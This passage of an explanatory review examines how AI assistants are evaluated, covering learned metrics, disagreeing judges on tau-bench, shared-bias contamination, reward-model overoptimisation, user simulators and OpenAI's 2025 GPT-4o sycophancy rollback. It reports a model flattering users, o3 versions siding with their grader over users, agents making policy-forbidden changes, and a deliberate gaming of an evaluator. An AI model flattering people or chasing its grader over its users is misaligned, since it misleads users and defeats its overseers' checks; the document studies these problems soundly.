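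Agreement levelled off at about 80 ratings in the three datasets that were large enough to test this. Ryan and colleagues measure it with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / all pairs

The most relevant of their five main tasks is CoGym, in which a person and an assistant plan a trip together. When the language model Qwen3-32B was the judge, tau was 0.365, which corresponds to ordering about 68 per cent of pairs correctly if there are no ties. With GPT-4o-mini, it was −0.034, no better than chance. Neither figure is precise, because the dataset has only 72 rated plans, 37 of which were used for fitting. Still, the difference is a reason to recheck a metric after replacing the model inside it. Ryan and colleagues likewise found that metrics built with one model work less well when another model runs them.

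They also test whether the metric reacts to the right things. Sensitivity is the share of outputs whose score drops after a language model has deliberately made them worse. Stability is

stability = 1 − average size of the change in score

after edits that should leave quality the same, such as rephrasing. A metric needs both, because one that gives everything the same score is perfectly stable and has a sensitivity of zero. In three datasets, AutoMetrics detected 81.0 to 97.8 per cent of the damaged outputs.

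Ryan and colleagues present these tests as convergent and discriminant evidence in the tradition of Campbell and Fiske. The tests are useful, but they don't compare the metric with measures of a different construct. A simple word count could pass both if the damage usually removes text and rephrasing keeps the length about the same. A language model also introduces the damage, and it may produce flaws that another language model easily notices.

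Ryan and colleagues used AutoMetrics to optimise an airline agent in τ-bench. The agent's success rate on 25 unseen tasks rose from 60 to 72 per cent. Optimising the benchmark's own pass-or-fail result instead gave 68 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Because the metric's labels came from that same result, the trial shows that a learned metric can replace an automatic check, but not what happens when the labels are people's opinions.

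### Three evaluators and the same episodes

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) applies different evaluators to the same 2,160 customer-service episodes from a newer version of τ-bench. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database with the correct one. A model judge reads the conversation. A simple rule checks only whether the agent changed the data when the task required it and left it alone otherwise.

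The judge, based on GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time when it judged an episode twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2 per cent of episodes. Its high reliability does not show whether its verdicts were right. To find out, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with their final labels, weighted to represent all episodes. In 11 of the 120, the agent made a change that the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that could not be cancelled.

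| Evaluator | Task handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision about changing data | Forbidden changes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 0 of 11 |
| Model judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 11 of 11 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 0 of 11 |
| Passing every episode | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | 11 of 11 |

In the last row, the judge was barely better at deciding whether the agent had handled the task correctly than a rule that passes everything. Nearly all its errors went in one direction, so averaging over more episodes would not cancel them. The simple rule has an advantage because it relies on someone specifying in advance which requests should lead to a change. A deployed service may lack that specification.

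A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the labels on 73.7 per cent of tasks and approved 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. When Im added the policy document to the judge's instructions, it caught all 11 but also rejected 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered fully correct. Changing a judge's instructions can thus replace one bias with another, and a developer needs human labels to tell which bias it has.

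The choice of human judge matters too. Im's annotators, who had read the policy and could see every change to the database, agreed with the benchmark's scoring on most tasks. But the people who played customers for Zhou and colleagues called 70.6 per cent of the failed episodes successful. A customer may be happy with a cancellation that the policy forbids.

### One model family in several roles

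Contamination, the leaking of a metric into its own criterion, is easy to overlook when one model family simulates the user, gives the reward and judges the result. Suppose training improves an assistant's real quality by 0.1 points, and adds 0.9 points' worth of features that this model family scores highly but people don't care about, such as extra headings. If the final judge shares a fraction s of that bias,

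reported gain = 0.1 + 0.9 × s

The measured gain is 1.0 with a judge from the same family (s = 1) and still 0.55 with a judge that shares half the bias. People notice a gain of 0.1.

*Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) describes how two researchers, Clarke and Dietz, deliberately demonstrated the mechanism with a search engine. After learning that a 2024 competition would use a particular language-model evaluator, they submitted a system that reordered its search results according to that evaluator's output, and the system scored well.

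The loop can also arise when no one intends to exploit it. Naous and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the ratings used to train their simulators and those in one of their test sets. On that test set, Gemini itself had the highest correlation of all the simulators, at 0.49, which is unsurprising because it wrote the ratings. Gemini also judged the assistants that trained with the simulators. The comparison with real people's ratings is therefore a more informative test of the simulators, but the study didn't test the assistants against human ratings.

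Caban gives a rough bound on how errors build up across the stages of an evaluation. If the tasks preserve 70 per cent of what they should measure, the simulated users 80 per cent and the judge 75 per cent, the result preserves at most 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). Caban presents the bound as conceptual, not as a theorem, and adds that it is too optimistic when one provider supplies every stage, because the stages then share biases.

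A judge's errors don't always come from sharing a model family with the assistant. In Im's experiment, GPT-4.1 models acted as agent, customer and judge, and the judge was far too lenient. But GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same provider, became far too strict when given the policy. The developer can find the cause by replacing the model in one role at a time. If the assistant's lead shrinks when only the judge changes, the original judge was probably favouring it.

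Even then, a disagreement between two judges doesn't show which is wrong. Thomas and colleagues argue that the standard should be the judgment of someone who knows the subject and had the original need. All language models may share a bias that such a person lacks, so replacing one model with another can't fully rule out contamination.

### Simulated gains that people did not notice

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when training keeps raising a reward model's score. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on data it had labelled, then optimised responses against the smaller models. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

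They describe how far the optimised responses have moved from the original ones by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. The large model's score then follows

d × (α − β × d) when choosing the best of n responses

d × (α − β × log d) in reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, choosing the best response works until d = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 candidates, and every further candidate makes the result worse. Larger reward models with more training data delayed the decline. The curves have shaped how developers think about overoptimisation, but no people judged the responses, so they show how one model departs from another.

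Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, included people. They trained copies of the same assistant, varying only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to act as a user. Another was the same underlying model, fine-tuned (trained further) on messages that real users had written to chatbots. The table shows how much each assistant improved on the starting model, as scored by model judges on a 100-point scale.

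| Simulated user in the test | Gain after training with the role-playing user | Gain after training with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing user | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| Role-playing user, real opening messages | 19.6 | 24.2 |
| Role-playing user with varied personalities | 16.7 | 21.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 12.0 | 21.6 |
| Fine-tuned user, based on newer conversations | 11.9 | 21.7 |

In a writing study with 283 people, participants preferred the first assistant to the starting model 50.6 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval: 46.5 to 54.9). They preferred the second 58.1 per cent of the time. A developer who tested both assistants only with the role-playing user would have found them equally good.

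Testing with unfamiliar simulators showed which assistant was better, but it still overstated the gains. The first assistant improved by about 12 points in these tests, but people hardly preferred it to the starting model. Participants often described its writing as stiff and full of bullet points. Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant per simulator, so luck in training may account for part of the difference between the assistants.

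The second assistant also did better on WildBench, a test built from real chatbot conversations, than it did with people. Three model judges from other providers preferred it to the starting model 68.4 per cent of the time. The tasks differed, which may explain some of the gap. Familiarity may also explain some of it, because WildBench comes from the same collection of conversations as the fine-tuned simulator's training messages.

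### Approval from real users and the sycophancy rollback

The danger remains when the reward is real people's approval. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

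OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Automatic evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. User approval was part of both the reward and the user trial, so the trial could not show that approval was the problem. Rating the model's responses for flattery would have been a more independent check, and model judges can evidently do this about as well as people.

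OpenAI's account cannot separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. A cleaner test is to make what earns reward conflict with what people want and see which the model follows. Højmark and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and that its users or developers favored another. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

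In ordinary use, graders and users mostly want the same thing, so good behaviour could come from deferring to either. This test works like discriminant evidence, applied to the model's behaviour instead of a metric. It covers one model and one run, and the conflict was artificial, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. A developer can still use the same design at several stages of training and treat growing deference to the grader as a reason to collect new human judgments.

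### Immediate approval and later judgments

OpenAI wrote in its first statement about the withdrawn update that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Opinions can change even within a conversation, and a criterion based on the first response would miss such changes. Wu and colleagues asked for ratings every three turns, and ratings of the untrained assistant fell between turns 6 and 9 while those of the CollabLLM assistant rose. Suh and colleagues found that people's preference for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user also tended to grow in later turns.

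After the conversation, people learn things they could not have known when they made their choice. For example, the code fails on a second file, or the airline reverses a cancellation that its policy did not allow. The participants who repeated their choices after three days had learned nothing of this kind, so the 32 per cent of answers that changed may be mostly noise. To separate noise from a real change of mind, a developer can have some people repeat the choice on the same day and others after a week. If the first group makes the same choice again 85 per cent of the time and the second only 68 per cent, noise alone does not explain the difference.

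A later judgment isn't necessarily better. People forget details, blame an assistant for bad luck, or never answer the follow-up, and those who had the worst experience may be the least likely to reply. For a joke or a bedtime story, the immediate reaction is nearly all that matters. For code, advice or a decision about money, the criterion should be a judgment the person makes after seeing the result, and the follow-up should ask what happened as well as whether they were satisfied.

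Developers train on immediate ratings because delayed ones are slow to collect. AutoMetrics suggests that a developer may not need many delayed ratings. Ratings from eighty people a week later might be enough to fit a first metric, and ratings from a separate group could test it, although Ryan and colleagues did not try this with delayed judgments. The developer should also compare how the immediate and delayed ratings rank the same assistants. If the rankings agree, immediate approval is an adequate criterion for that task. If people like an assistant on the day but not a week later, a metric that accurately predicts immediate approval will select the wrong assistant.
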